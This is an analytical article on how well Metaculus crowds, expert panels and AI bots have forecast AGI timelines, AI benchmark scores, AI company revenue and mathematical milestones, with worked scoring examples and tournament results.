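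| Early 2020 | 2050 | not yet open | The Decoder |
| Spring 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| February 2025 | 2026 (2025 – 2029) | April 4, 2030 (Oct 2026 – Apr 2038) | Metaculus |
| About spring 2025 | February 7, 2027 (Nov 2025 – Dec 2029) | | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | May 2, 2027 (Dec 2025 – May 2030) | | Metaculus |
| September 2025 | April 16, 2027 (Jan 2026 – May 2030) | | Metaculus |
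| Mid-October 2025 | August 15, 2027 (Mar 2026 – Mar 2031) | October 2033 | Barnett |
| End of October 2025 | October 17, 2027 | June 2033 (Oct 2028 – Jun 2045) | Anthony |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| June 2026 | June 23, 2028 (Nov 2026 – Mar 2032) | February 2033 (Mar 2029 – Jun 2041) | Metaculus |
| July 2026 | September 3, 2027 (Sep 2026 – Nov 2029) | November 8, 2030 (Mar 2028 – Oct 2036) | Metaculus |

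Two of the dates are uncertain. The "spring 2025" copy is undated, but its count of 1,645 forecasters puts it between February, when Metaculus showed 1,591, and July. The copy used for the last row has two dates, July 26 and October 26, 2026. If the October date is right, the drop since June may be partly a response to GPT-6 Astra.

Most of the movement happened between the spring of 2022 and the spring of 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. The weak AGI median came almost 17 years closer in that year, and the general AI median about 26 years closer. Both medians moved later during 2025. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) found that most well-known AI researchers and forecasters also pushed their dates back in 2025, but that every one of them who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. *What the hell happened with AGI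 timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) gives the example of the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later.

From the end of October to June, the median date on Metaculus's general AI question moved four months earlier, while the median on its weak AGI question moved eight months later, about as much time as had passed. This makes sense if forecasters were following the criteria. Better coding agents bring many advances closer, but they don't make anyone more likely to publish a run of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the game named in the weak AGI question's criteria.

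### When a drift is a sign of error

A forecaster who expects to raise her probability next month should raise it now. FutureSearch puts this as a rule that good Bayesians, people who update their beliefs by the laws of probability, shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next update. For any fixed event, today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later:

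p(today) = E[p(later)]

The rule applies to the probability of an event, such as weak AGI arriving before 2030, but not to a median date, which can move in a predictable direction even if forecasters make no mistakes.

Suppose that in 2020 a forecaster gives a 40% chance to fast progress, in which AGI arrives between 2025 and 2035 with every date equally likely, and a 60% chance to slow progress, in which it arrives between 2035 and 2075. She also gives a program that can write good essays a 60% chance of appearing by 2023 if progress is fast, and 20% if it is slow.

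| | Chance of this | AGI by 2035 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her forecast in 2020 | | 40% | 2041 |
| The program appears | 36% | 67% | 2032 |
| The program doesn't appear | 64% | 25% | 2048 |

Her later probabilities of AGI by 2035 average 40%, since 0.36 × 67% + 0.64 × 25% = 40%. She has followed the rule, but her median still jumps by nine years if the program appears. Her forecasts on jobs, chips and AI regulation would probably jump at the same time, so counting each jump as a separate mistake would count one surprise many times.

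If the program appears but AGI has not arrived by 2030, half of the dates in the fast case have passed, so the chance that she is in the fast case falls from two thirds to a half. Her median moves from 2032 to 2035. She could have predicted that a few years without AGI would have this effect. A sensible forecaster's median therefore tends to move gradually later when little happens, and sometimes jumps earlier. A long run of small moves earlier would be more suspicious than a single jump of the same total size.

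Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge*, a narrower question about a system that learns the game in under 30 minutes, clearly shows the forecast date creeping later. In December 2024 the median was July 27, 2025. By March 2025 it was October 18, 2025, so the date had moved back almost three months in about three months. In a later copy from Metaculus, it was April 29, 2026.

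The leap in 2022 and 2023 is harder to excuse. A rational forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance has at most a one in five chance of ever reaching 50%, because otherwise her later probabilities would average more than 10%. In early 2020, when the median was 2050, the crowd might have given a 10% chance to weak AGI before January 2026. By the spring of 2023 it gave 50%. If that rough guess of 10% is right, a well-calibrated forecaster would make such a move at most 20% of the time, which is mild evidence that the early forecasts put weak AGI too late. If the crowd started at 5%, the limit would be 10% and the evidence stronger.

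The rule describes one person, though, and the crowd kept changing. The weak AGI question had about 20 forecasters at first, 747 in the spring of 2023 and about 1,800 in 2026. People who joined because of ChatGPT could have moved the median to an earlier date even if nobody changed their mind. The weighting makes this more likely, because with 1,800 forecasters the formula for the Community Prediction gives half of the total weight to the newest 57 or so forecasts. A few dozen excited or gloomy people can move the prediction a long way in a week, and this may partly explain the drop after June 2026.

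### The demand for a scored record

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, wrote in late 2021 that he expected AGI well before 2050. The general AI median was then in the 2050s. When it fell to the 2030s the following spring, he presented this as a move towards his view that he could have predicted. Some Metaculus users replied that he should enter his own forecasts. He had never given a full set of probabilities by year, so nobody could calculate whether he had done better than the crowd, or by how much.

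Yudkowsky's defenders thought this demand was excessive. A person can say that one forecast is wrong without claiming to forecast better in general. A physicist, for example, might reasonably reject a single Metaculus forecast about fusion without first ranking highly on the site. The rankings also partly reward time spent there. Yudkowsky had also stated in writing which way the median would move before it moved.

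Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress, objected more convincingly that anyone who says a forecasting method fails should name one that works better and test the two against each other. Christiano had extrapolated trends himself and said he had given at least a 25% chance that making language models larger would improve them as much as it did. He found that Yudkowsky would commit to almost no concrete predictions.

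Christiano and Yudkowsky did agree on one bet, about whether an AI system would be capable of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at less than 8%, and Yudkowsky at more than 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. If we treat 8% and 16% as their exact estimates, the result was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favor Yudkowsky by two to one. A failure would have favored Christiano by only 92 to 84. The bet is useful evidence, but it would take many more like it to justify ignoring a crowd's forecast.

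Even a long record on short-range questions might not settle a dispute about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict faster gains on benchmarks. But people who agree about benchmarks can still disagree about AGI. Eli Lifland, who helped to write a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, and Ege Erdil, who won two prizes in the essay contest, disagree mainly about how much benchmarks reveal about general ability, so next year's scores can't show which of them is right. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that members of expert forecasting groups earned their reputations on near-term current events and may be no better than others at predicting something radically new.

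More recent evidence supports the view that forecasters expected AI to progress too slowly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd included himself among those who had underestimated it.

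The weak AGI question fits this picture less well. Its median of January 2026 has passed, as has its median when the Manifold market opened, October 18, 2025. If the question resolves on its latest median, in September 2027, the 2020 forecast will have been 22 years too late and the 2023 forecast about 20 months too early. Anyone who had extended the drift in 2023 would have expected the median to keep moving earlier, but it moved later for most of the next three years.

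### Whether the criteria match what people mean by AGI

On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed it had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted one. If the two men are right, AGI in their sense exists, even though the Atari game requirement in Metaculus's *weak* version may still be unmet.

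The criteria can also be too easy. A system could meet all four conditions for weak AGI and still be unable to do most office jobs, because the conditions don't cover long projects, learning on the job or the quality of professional work. When Anthony wrote them in 2020, they probably seemed a reasonable stand-in for general ability, since no program was close to meeting all four. AI companies then built systems that became very good at language and mathematics first, so a system could meet some of the conditions but not others.

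Barnett's version is stricter, but a system that many people wouldn't call AGI might still satisfy it. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave this a 76% chance, but the market was tiny and depends on its creator's opinion. In the spring of 2026, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute used a much more demanding definition. The system must outperform the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost (Lee, 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*). The panel's median was 2050. Superforecasters gave 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

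In June, Metaculus's median forecast for general AI was February 2033, about 17 years before the panel's. The forecasters and the definitions both differ, so it is impossible to say how much of the gap comes from the definitions. A reader who sees only "AGI by 2033" and "AGI by 2050" could easily think the two groups disagree completely, when they are partly predicting different things.

Some Metaculus users may also be answering the title instead of the criteria, entering a date for "weakly general AI" based on how close they think AI is to human ability. Others consider the criteria themselves, such as the SAT rule and the Atari game. The median combines both groups' forecasts in unknown proportions. The slip in the weak AGI median during early 2026 suggests that users who read the criteria had some influence, but the sharp drop afterwards is harder to explain by the criteria.

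These are real faults, but it is worse for a forecast to be too vague to judge. Lee discusses the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it. Benaich has a good habit of grading his own predictions each year, but it is hard to see how he will grade this one. A panel of three people could apply Metaculus's criteria, though they may identify the wrong moment.

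### Scoring a question that hasn't resolved

Each forecast on these questions includes the chance of arrival by many dates that have already passed. In July 2025, for example, the crowd gave a 25% chance to weak AGI before December 28, 2025. If it didn't happen, that prediction has a Brier score of 0.06, which is good, since lower is better. The crowd of spring 2023 gave almost the same event a 50% chance, which would score 0.25. A crowd that gave it 10% in 2020 would score 0.01, the best of the three.

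Until weak AGI arrives, this way of scoring always makes the forecasters who expected it last look best, because every date that passes counts as a No. Once it arrives, the order could reverse. Dillon had the opposite problem, because only surprisingly early events had resolved. The passing dates do give some information about recent forecasts. Since the spring of 2023, the weak AGI median has mostly been one to three years away. If the true chance of arrival had been constant, with a median wait of two years, there would still be about a one in three chance that weak AGI would not have arrived by the summer of 2026, so the crowd's failure so far is compatible with good forecasting.

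The question could still resolve to a date that has already passed. Under Anthony's rules, the answer is the date on which someone first described the successful system in public, and the judges may reach their decision much later. If they decided in 2027 that a model first described in 2025 had met the criteria, the question would resolve to 2025.

When Metaculus resolves the question, its own scores will be of little use for judging the forecasts that people quote. The spot score will use the forecast from January 20, 2020, two days after the question opened. The scores that cover the question's whole lifetime will count every day from the resolution until 2200 as zero, if the usual rule for early resolutions applies. Someone who had forecast perfectly from the first day would then receive about 4% of the points if the question resolved in September 2027.

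## Questions on single AI milestones

Questions on general AI can stay open for decades, but questions on a single achievement, such as an olympiad medal or a benchmark score, usually resolve within a few years. The table below covers eight such questions with known outcomes, on mathematics, programming, company finances and regulation. The selection isn't random and favors questions where an old copy of a Metaculus page shows the Community Prediction at least a month before the answer. Such copies survive by chance, so the forecast dates vary, and for two of the questions no early forecast seems to have survived. Parentheses show the middle half of a forecast's probability distribution.

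| Question | Community Prediction | Outcome | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will an AI win gold at the International Olympiad in Informatics? | Dec 2024: January 7, 2026 (Mar 2025 – Jun 2027) | February 3, 2025 | 11 months too late |
| Will AI solve the next Millennium Prize Problem? | Dec 2024: 40% | Yes, September 2026 | 60 points too low |
| Will AI solve a Millennium Prize Problem before July 2025? | Jan 2025: 0.8% | No | Under 1 point |
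| What will be the best FrontierMath score by the end of 2025? | Feb 2025: 65.7% (52% – 78%) | 40.7% | 25 points too high |
| What will OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI's combined annualized revenue be at the end of 2025? | Feb 2025: $15.7 billion ($8.7 – 29.8 billion) | $30.4 billion | Too low by about half |
| In which year will OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic first be worth $1 trillion? | Sep 2025: 2027 most likely (33%), 2026 at 20% | 2026 | A year too late |
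| Will an AI model handle three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability in 2026? | None recovered | Yes, April 2026 | Unknown |
| Will the US restrict computing power before 2026? | None recovered | No | Unknown |

Of the six forecasts whose error is known, four underestimated progress or put it too late, one greatly overestimated it, and one was right.

### Mathematics and programming

The International Olympiad in Informatics is a programming contest for school students. In a December 2024 copy of Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022), the first quartile of the 41 forecasters' prediction was March 17, 2025, so they gave less than a 25% chance of a gold medal by early February. The question, written by the user qumeric, resolved to February 3, 2025, the same date as a paper in which OpenAI reported a gold-medal score for its o3 model.

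Forecasts about the International Math Olympiad are harder to score. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025, but the Metaculus questions with surviving forecasts had narrower conditions. *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad* (2024) required a model that the public could use, and *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* required open-source software. OpenAI's experimental model met neither condition, and both questions were still open that November. In March 2025, the median forecast for a public model was December 2025. By November, it had moved to July 2026, around the time of the next olympiad. The median for an open-source system barely moved, from July 2026 in October 2024 to late August 2026 a year later.

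Traders on the play-money market Manifold did bet on the simple question of whether an AI would win gold. On July 12, a week before OpenAI announced its result, Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* gave a 45% chance of this happening by the end of 2025. The traders had little information. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans*, three people at OpenAI had decided to try only a few months before the contest.

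The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. Mathematicians had solved one of them before September 8, 2026, when OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. The company had put about 10,000 AI agents on the problem on August 28 and had a solution within 88 hours, according to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

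isinlor (2020) opened the Metaculus question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI*. In December 2024, Metaculus's Community Prediction was 40%, and the middle half of users' forecasts ran from 20% to 65%. By November 2025 it was 38%, almost unchanged after a year that included the olympiad gold. The 40% forecast has a Brier score of 0.36, worse than always forecasting 50%.

The error in timing was larger. In November 2025 the median date for the next solution, by a person or a machine, was September 2031, and the first quartile was October 2028. The solution came ten months after that forecast. The forecasters had still expected progress to be nearly three times as fast as in the past, since one solution in 25 years, at a constant rate, implies a median wait of about 17 years.

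Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is stricter and will take longer to resolve, because it also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Its median forecast in August 2025 was August 2035. Administrators may have to decide what "independently" means. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method that he and a colleague were using on a related one. OpenAI denied the allegations, Scientific American reported.

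Over shorter periods the crowd did well. In January 2025, 75 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* gave AI a 0.8% chance of solving one within six months, though almost any informed person would have given a low number. A harder question, Metaculus' *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems*, was how many of a list of unsolved mathematical problems AI would have solved by May 1, 2026. The 118 forecasters gave 37% to two or more, and so 63% to the correct answer, one or none. According to Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, the closing forecast for MATH, an older test of competition problems, was 95% and the best score was 94.8%. That forecast dates from the end of the period, though, and no earlier one seems to survive.

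For software, the usual measure comes from METR, which tests AI models. It estimates the longest tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. One question in a contest for readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten was whether a model would reach three hours at 80% reliability during 2026. The contest used the forecasts standing on January 17, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, but the Metaculus figure for that day has not been found. An undated copy of Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* shows 79%, but that forecast is from a different crowd. Todd reports that a model reached three hours in April.

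### The AI 2027 series and company revenue

In June 2025 Metaculus opened a set of 16 questions on *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors. In the scenario, AI agents begin to automate AI research in 2027, which sets off a very rapid rise in AI abilities and an arms race between the US and China. *Forecast AI 2027* (ChristianWilliams, 2025) presented the questions as a way to evaluate the scenario through milestones in AI capabilities, the US-China race and government oversight. The scenario's authors gave input on the questions, and users could suggest more. Metaculus lists the questions as a "question series", separately from its tournaments, and doesn't appear to have offered prizes for them.

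One of the few questions with a known outcome is Metaculus' *Which year will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic first reach a valuation* (2025), which concerns a valuation of at least $1 trillion. In mid-September 2025 the crowd gave 2026 a 20% chance, according to a panel beside will_aldred's (2024) *When will the first company with a market cap above the given*, a question about companies with an AI chief executive. By October 30 the figure was 47%, according to Metaculus. News reports that OpenAI might list its shares in 2026 at a valuation of $1 trillion probably explain part of the rise. One of the companies had passed the mark by November 19, 2026, when Anthropic ended its first day on the stock market worth about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

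Another question in the series is whether one of the three companies will have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. At the end of October 2025, 141 forecasters gave this a 54% chance (IY, 2025, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic have revenue of at least $100B*). The question is due to resolve in January 2028. The forecast now looks too low, because Anthropic's revenue had reached a rate of around $65 billion a year by September 2026, although that rate isn't the same as revenue over a full year.

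The scenario has a mixed record. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), its authors judged that events were moving about 70–90% as fast as they had predicted. But its revenue forecast was too low. As Todd points out, it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, far below Anthropic's $65 billion. Part of this gap may come from accounting. According to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue when customers buy through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

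Metaculus users made a similar error about 2025. Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) covered the three companies' combined annualized revenues, meaning the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. In early February, the median forecast from seven forecasters was $15.7 billion. A Harvard student group posted its own copy of the question, Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2025), where nine forecasters reached $18.2 billion by February 17. The actual total was $30.4 billion.

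The first group's range was better than its median. Its upper quartile was $29.8 billion, so it gave nearly a one in four chance to a result as high as the actual one. The student group's range was narrower and ended at $26.2 billion. According to Metaculus, the larger question's forecast had risen to $29.9 billion by August, so users corrected the error with four months to go. Looking only at the winter forecasts, or only at the final one, would give the wrong idea of how predictable the result was.

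### Other groups on the same events

Metaculus copied its end-of-2025 questions from a survey by AI Digest, a project that explains AI trends to the public. The survey's 421 respondents were mostly people early in AI careers who expected rapid progress. The survey ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, and OpenAI announced o3 partway through (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). The Metaculus figures below come from an undated copy of Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, apparently from spring 2025, and the results come from Epoch AI.

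| End of 2025 | Before o3 | AI Digest median | Metaculus, spring 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 59.8% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 90.2% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 73.9% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72% | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 = human reference) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.22 | 1.13 |

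Metaculus users expected more progress than the survey's respondents on all five tests. This made them more accurate on Cybench and OSWorld and less accurate on the other three. On the four tests with percentage scores, they missed by about 9 points on average, compared with 10 for the survey. This is a weak result because Metaculus users had seen o3 and a few more months of news, though each question had few forecasters.

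Metaculus users overestimated three of the five scores, underestimated one and got OSWorld almost exactly right, so their forecasts didn't underestimate AI progress overall. In July 2025, Manifold traders expected a top FrontierMath score of 55%, which was also too high, according to Manifold's *Top FrontierMath score in 2025*.

Todd's comparison has a different result because it mostly covers later forecasts and a different group. He used figures from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs and describes in *Introducing LEAP*. Its members include AI experts and superforecasters. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most members expected. The actual score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On the same test, a few months apart, the Metaculus crowd's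 forecast was too high and LEAP members' forecasts were far too low. The two groups may have started from different scores, since a company's own result can be well above what outsiders measure.

The panel also underestimated the pace of change on other questions. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Most participants expected AI to reach METR's three-hour mark at the end of 2026, about eight months later than it did. Todd's forecasts were usually closer, but he predicted a score of 23% at the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, and the score was already 53% a year earlier.

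No group did well at forecasting when AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. In July 2025, traders on Manifold's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem* gave a 31% chance that it would happen in 2025–2029. This looks like the best of these forecasts, although the market covered only years up to 2050.

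In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. He credits the figure to "top human and AI superforecasters" but doesn't name them. He had been talking to staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, but it isn't clear that the figure came from them, and nothing indicates that it came from Metaculus.

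The Metaculus crowd might have given a similar answer, however. In November 2025 it gave about a 25% chance of a solution by anyone before October 2028. If that chance was spread evenly over the months, the chance of a solution before the end of 2026 was about 10%. Multiplying by the 38% chance that AI would be the solver gives roughly 4%. This estimate is rough because it combines forecasts by two different groups and assumes that an early solution was no more likely than a late one to come from AI.

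### Why the forecasts missed

Todd blames his early misses partly on averaging two trends. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Suppose AI can complete five-hour tasks today, and that task length doubles every six months on the old trend but every four months on the new one. In a year, AI will complete 20-hour tasks on the old trend or 40-hour tasks on the new one. A forecaster who can't tell which trend will hold might predict 28 hours, and if the new trend continues, her forecasts will be too low on every question of this sort.

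Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, documented a case of this in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. In January 2026 the best model could complete five-hour tasks about half the time. The older trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, but Cotra raised her median forecast to 24 because progress might have sped up. The next month METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. Her first forecast was a reasonable compromise on the evidence, but within a few weeks she had abandoned it and guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

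This explanation fails for the Metaculus forecasts of 2025 benchmark scores. Averaging a slow trend with a fast one should have made those forecasts too low, but most were too high. The explanation doesn't fit the revenue forecasts well either. Many AI Digest respondents assumed that revenue would keep growing two to three times a year, but it grew almost fivefold.

Todd's other explanation is that he misread percentage scores. When a score grows exponentially, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%. Scores can't pass 100%, so tracking the odds, p/(1 − p), is safer because they can keep growing at a steady rate as the score nears 100%.

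FrontierMath scores offer a way to test this. The score was 24% after o3 and 40.7% a year later, so the odds slightly more than doubled. At that pace the score would have been about 55% in September 2026, far below the actual 94%. On these numbers, a forecaster who read the curve correctly would still have guessed too low, because progress accelerated. But if the starting point is the 2% from just before o3, the odds grew about 34-fold in 13 months, and the same pace leads to about 89% in September 2026. A forecaster would therefore have come close by treating o3 as one step in a fast trend, but not by treating it as a single lucky jump. It isn't possible to tell from the curve alone which reading was right at the time.

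Forecasters who knew about s-curves could still overestimate progress. Epoch AI found that some AI Digest respondents expected SWE-bench scores to climb quickly because they were on the "steep part of the s-curve", and their group's forecast was 7 points too high.

A further possibility is that a long list of misses contains only a few separate surprises. If n errors have an average correlation ρ with each other, they carry about as much evidence as

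n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten misses with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two. The failures since 2025 fall into about three clusters: AI became much better at mathematics, it became much better at long programming tasks, and AI companies' revenue grew much faster than anyone had planned for. The revenue questions, the $1 trillion question and the superforecasters' $90 billion all belong to the last of these. If three surprises were independent and each was equally likely to go either way, all three would point the same way one time in four.

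This weakens the claim that forecasters have a permanent bias, and Alexander notes that some experts don't think there is a problem at all. But it doesn't excuse the size of the errors, because a forecaster who knows that her questions depend on a common cause should use wide ranges on all of them, as the seven Metaculus users did for revenue. The crowd's range for the next Millennium solution was 7 years wide, and the actual date was still two years before the start of that range.

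### Economic and social effects

The 2025 results nearly reverse Prieto's 2023 finding that forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much elsewhere. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue, which she called the opposite of the conventional wisdom. The AI Digest group's revenue forecast of $16 billion was almost as far off as Metaculus's.

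Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure. The AI Digest survey gave a baseline of $4.7 billion, which used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, but by December the companies' revenue was about $6.4 billion. Someone who expected revenue to triple would have answered $14 billion starting from $4.7 billion, or $19 billion starting from $6.4 billion, and both are well short of $30.4 billion.

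Forecasts of public attention, by contrast, were too high. AI Digest respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did, up from about 0.4%. Some had expected job losses or fears about safety to push the figure far higher. The LEAP panel forecast that AI would be used for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the result was 5.7%. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by the autumn of 2026, and he considers that correct so far.

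The crowd also underestimated OpenAI's risk ratings. OpenAI grades its models by how much they could help someone cause catastrophic harm. A "High" rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats meant, among other things, that a model could give real help to people with only basic training. The Metaculus copy from spring 2025 has a 40% chance of such a rating by the end of the year, and the AI Digest median was 30%. OpenAI did report a "High" rating by then.

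There is too little evidence on regulation to find a direction. Two linked forecasts depended on the table's question about US limits on computing power. One was for when AI would be able to develop AI software if the limits came, and the other was for when it would if they didn't. The question resolved No, so Metaculus annulled the forecast that assumed limits. Metaculus also shows a 39.9% chance of such limits before 2050. Spread evenly, that is about 2% a year, so most users probably expected the question to resolve No.

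The questions about the largest economic changes remain open. According to Metaculus, nine forecasters in June 2026 gave a 70% chance that the top two AI companies will together earn more than $1 trillion a year in 2030. Eleven forecasters gave a 6% chance that employment in finance and professional services, the US sectors most dependent on knowledge work, will fall by more than 1% in any single month before 2030.

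## Tournaments between AI systems and human forecasters

Since the third quarter of 2024, Metaculus has held tournaments between AI bots and its Pro Forecasters. It first called them the AI Benchmarking Series and has called them FutureEval since February 2026. Open Philanthropy's $532,400 grant was for tournaments of this kind. They measure how well AI predicts events of all sorts, such as elections, gasoline prices and car sales, not how well people predict progress in AI.

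### How a season works

Metaculus tests bots on live questions, whose outcomes nobody knows yet. In the spring of 2026, for example, bots forecast how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before March 15. Testing them on past events would be quicker, but a bot's language model is trained on much of the public web up to some date, so its training data may include the answers. A search for older news can also bring up articles published after the event.

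Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers the season that ran from January 7 to April 15. It had 173 bots, 111 of them from outside the company, and the outside developers competed for $50,000. Metaculus opened a new question every two hours, day and night, and closed it after 90 minutes, so only an automated system could keep up. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions, leaving 297.

Ten Pros answered a random sample of about a third of these questions, and 99 of the sampled questions counted. The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts and answered in the last 90 minutes of the three days. Answering late gave the bots a small advantage because they always had the latest news, while a Pro had to come back to the question near the deadline to use it.

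The main comparison is between a team of ten Pros and a team of ten bots. On yes-or-no questions, Metaculus uses the median forecast of each team. It picks the ten bots with the highest total scores on the questions that the Pros didn't answer. Picking them by their scores on the shared questions would have favored bots that happened to be lucky on the questions used for the comparison.

### Peer scores and head-to-head scores

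A peer score shows how much better a forecaster did than the others on the same question. It is the average gap between her log score and theirs, multiplied by 100:

Peer score = 100 × average of ln(p / q) over the other forecasters

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and q is the probability another forecaster gave to it. If three people give 90%, 70% and 50% to an event that happens, their peer scores are +42, +4 and −46. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero. A hard question lowers everyone's log score but doesn't necessarily change the gaps between forecasters, so peer scores mostly avoid the problem of question difficulty that complicated the dispute over Metaculus's AI record.

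The head-to-head score applies the same formula to two teams, using their forecasts at the moment the question closes:

Head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* gives the real example of a question on whether China's youth unemployment rate would be above 18% in August 2024. The Pros' forecast was 6%, because they expected July's jump to fade, as it usually did. The bots' forecast was 62%. The rate stayed above 18%, so the bots' score was 100 × ln(0.62/0.06), or +234. If it had fallen below 18%, they would have scored 100 × ln(0.38/0.94), or −91.

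A single question can have a large effect on the bots' average score. In early 2025 the Pros gave a 0.7% chance that a Metaculus bot would reach the top 100 of a contest against humans, since the two bots entered were then ranked 277th and 299th. The bots' forecast was 81%, apparently because they had not found those rankings and their forecast was too optimistic about AI. One of the two entrants finished 25th. The bots scored +475 on this question, enough to raise the average of a 96-question season by about 5 points.

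An average of −20 means that the bot team typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, since e^−0.2 is about 0.82. For example, the bot team might give it about 65% when the Pros gave it 80%.

### Six seasons against the Pros

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
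| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

Zero would mean that the teams did equally well. The interval for summer 2026 follows from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports.

The bots didn't gain on the Pros in the first four seasons. Their score dropped in early 2025 partly because Metaculus had added multiple-choice questions. The bot team scored −37.5 on those, according to Wilson and Bash, two Metaculus employees who analyzed that season. But the bots didn't improve on yes-or-no questions either, scoring −11.3, −8.9, −9.8 and −14.8 over the four seasons.

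Yet the bots were probably getting better. Metaculus kept entering a bot that used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and it fell from 4th place in the first season to 17th in the second and 44th out of 45 in the third, as newer bots overtook it. The Pros may have improved at a similar pace. Wilson and Bash suggest that the Pros had practiced as a team and had better AI tools for their research. If so, the human benchmark measures how well people forecast with AI, and it will rise as the tools improve.

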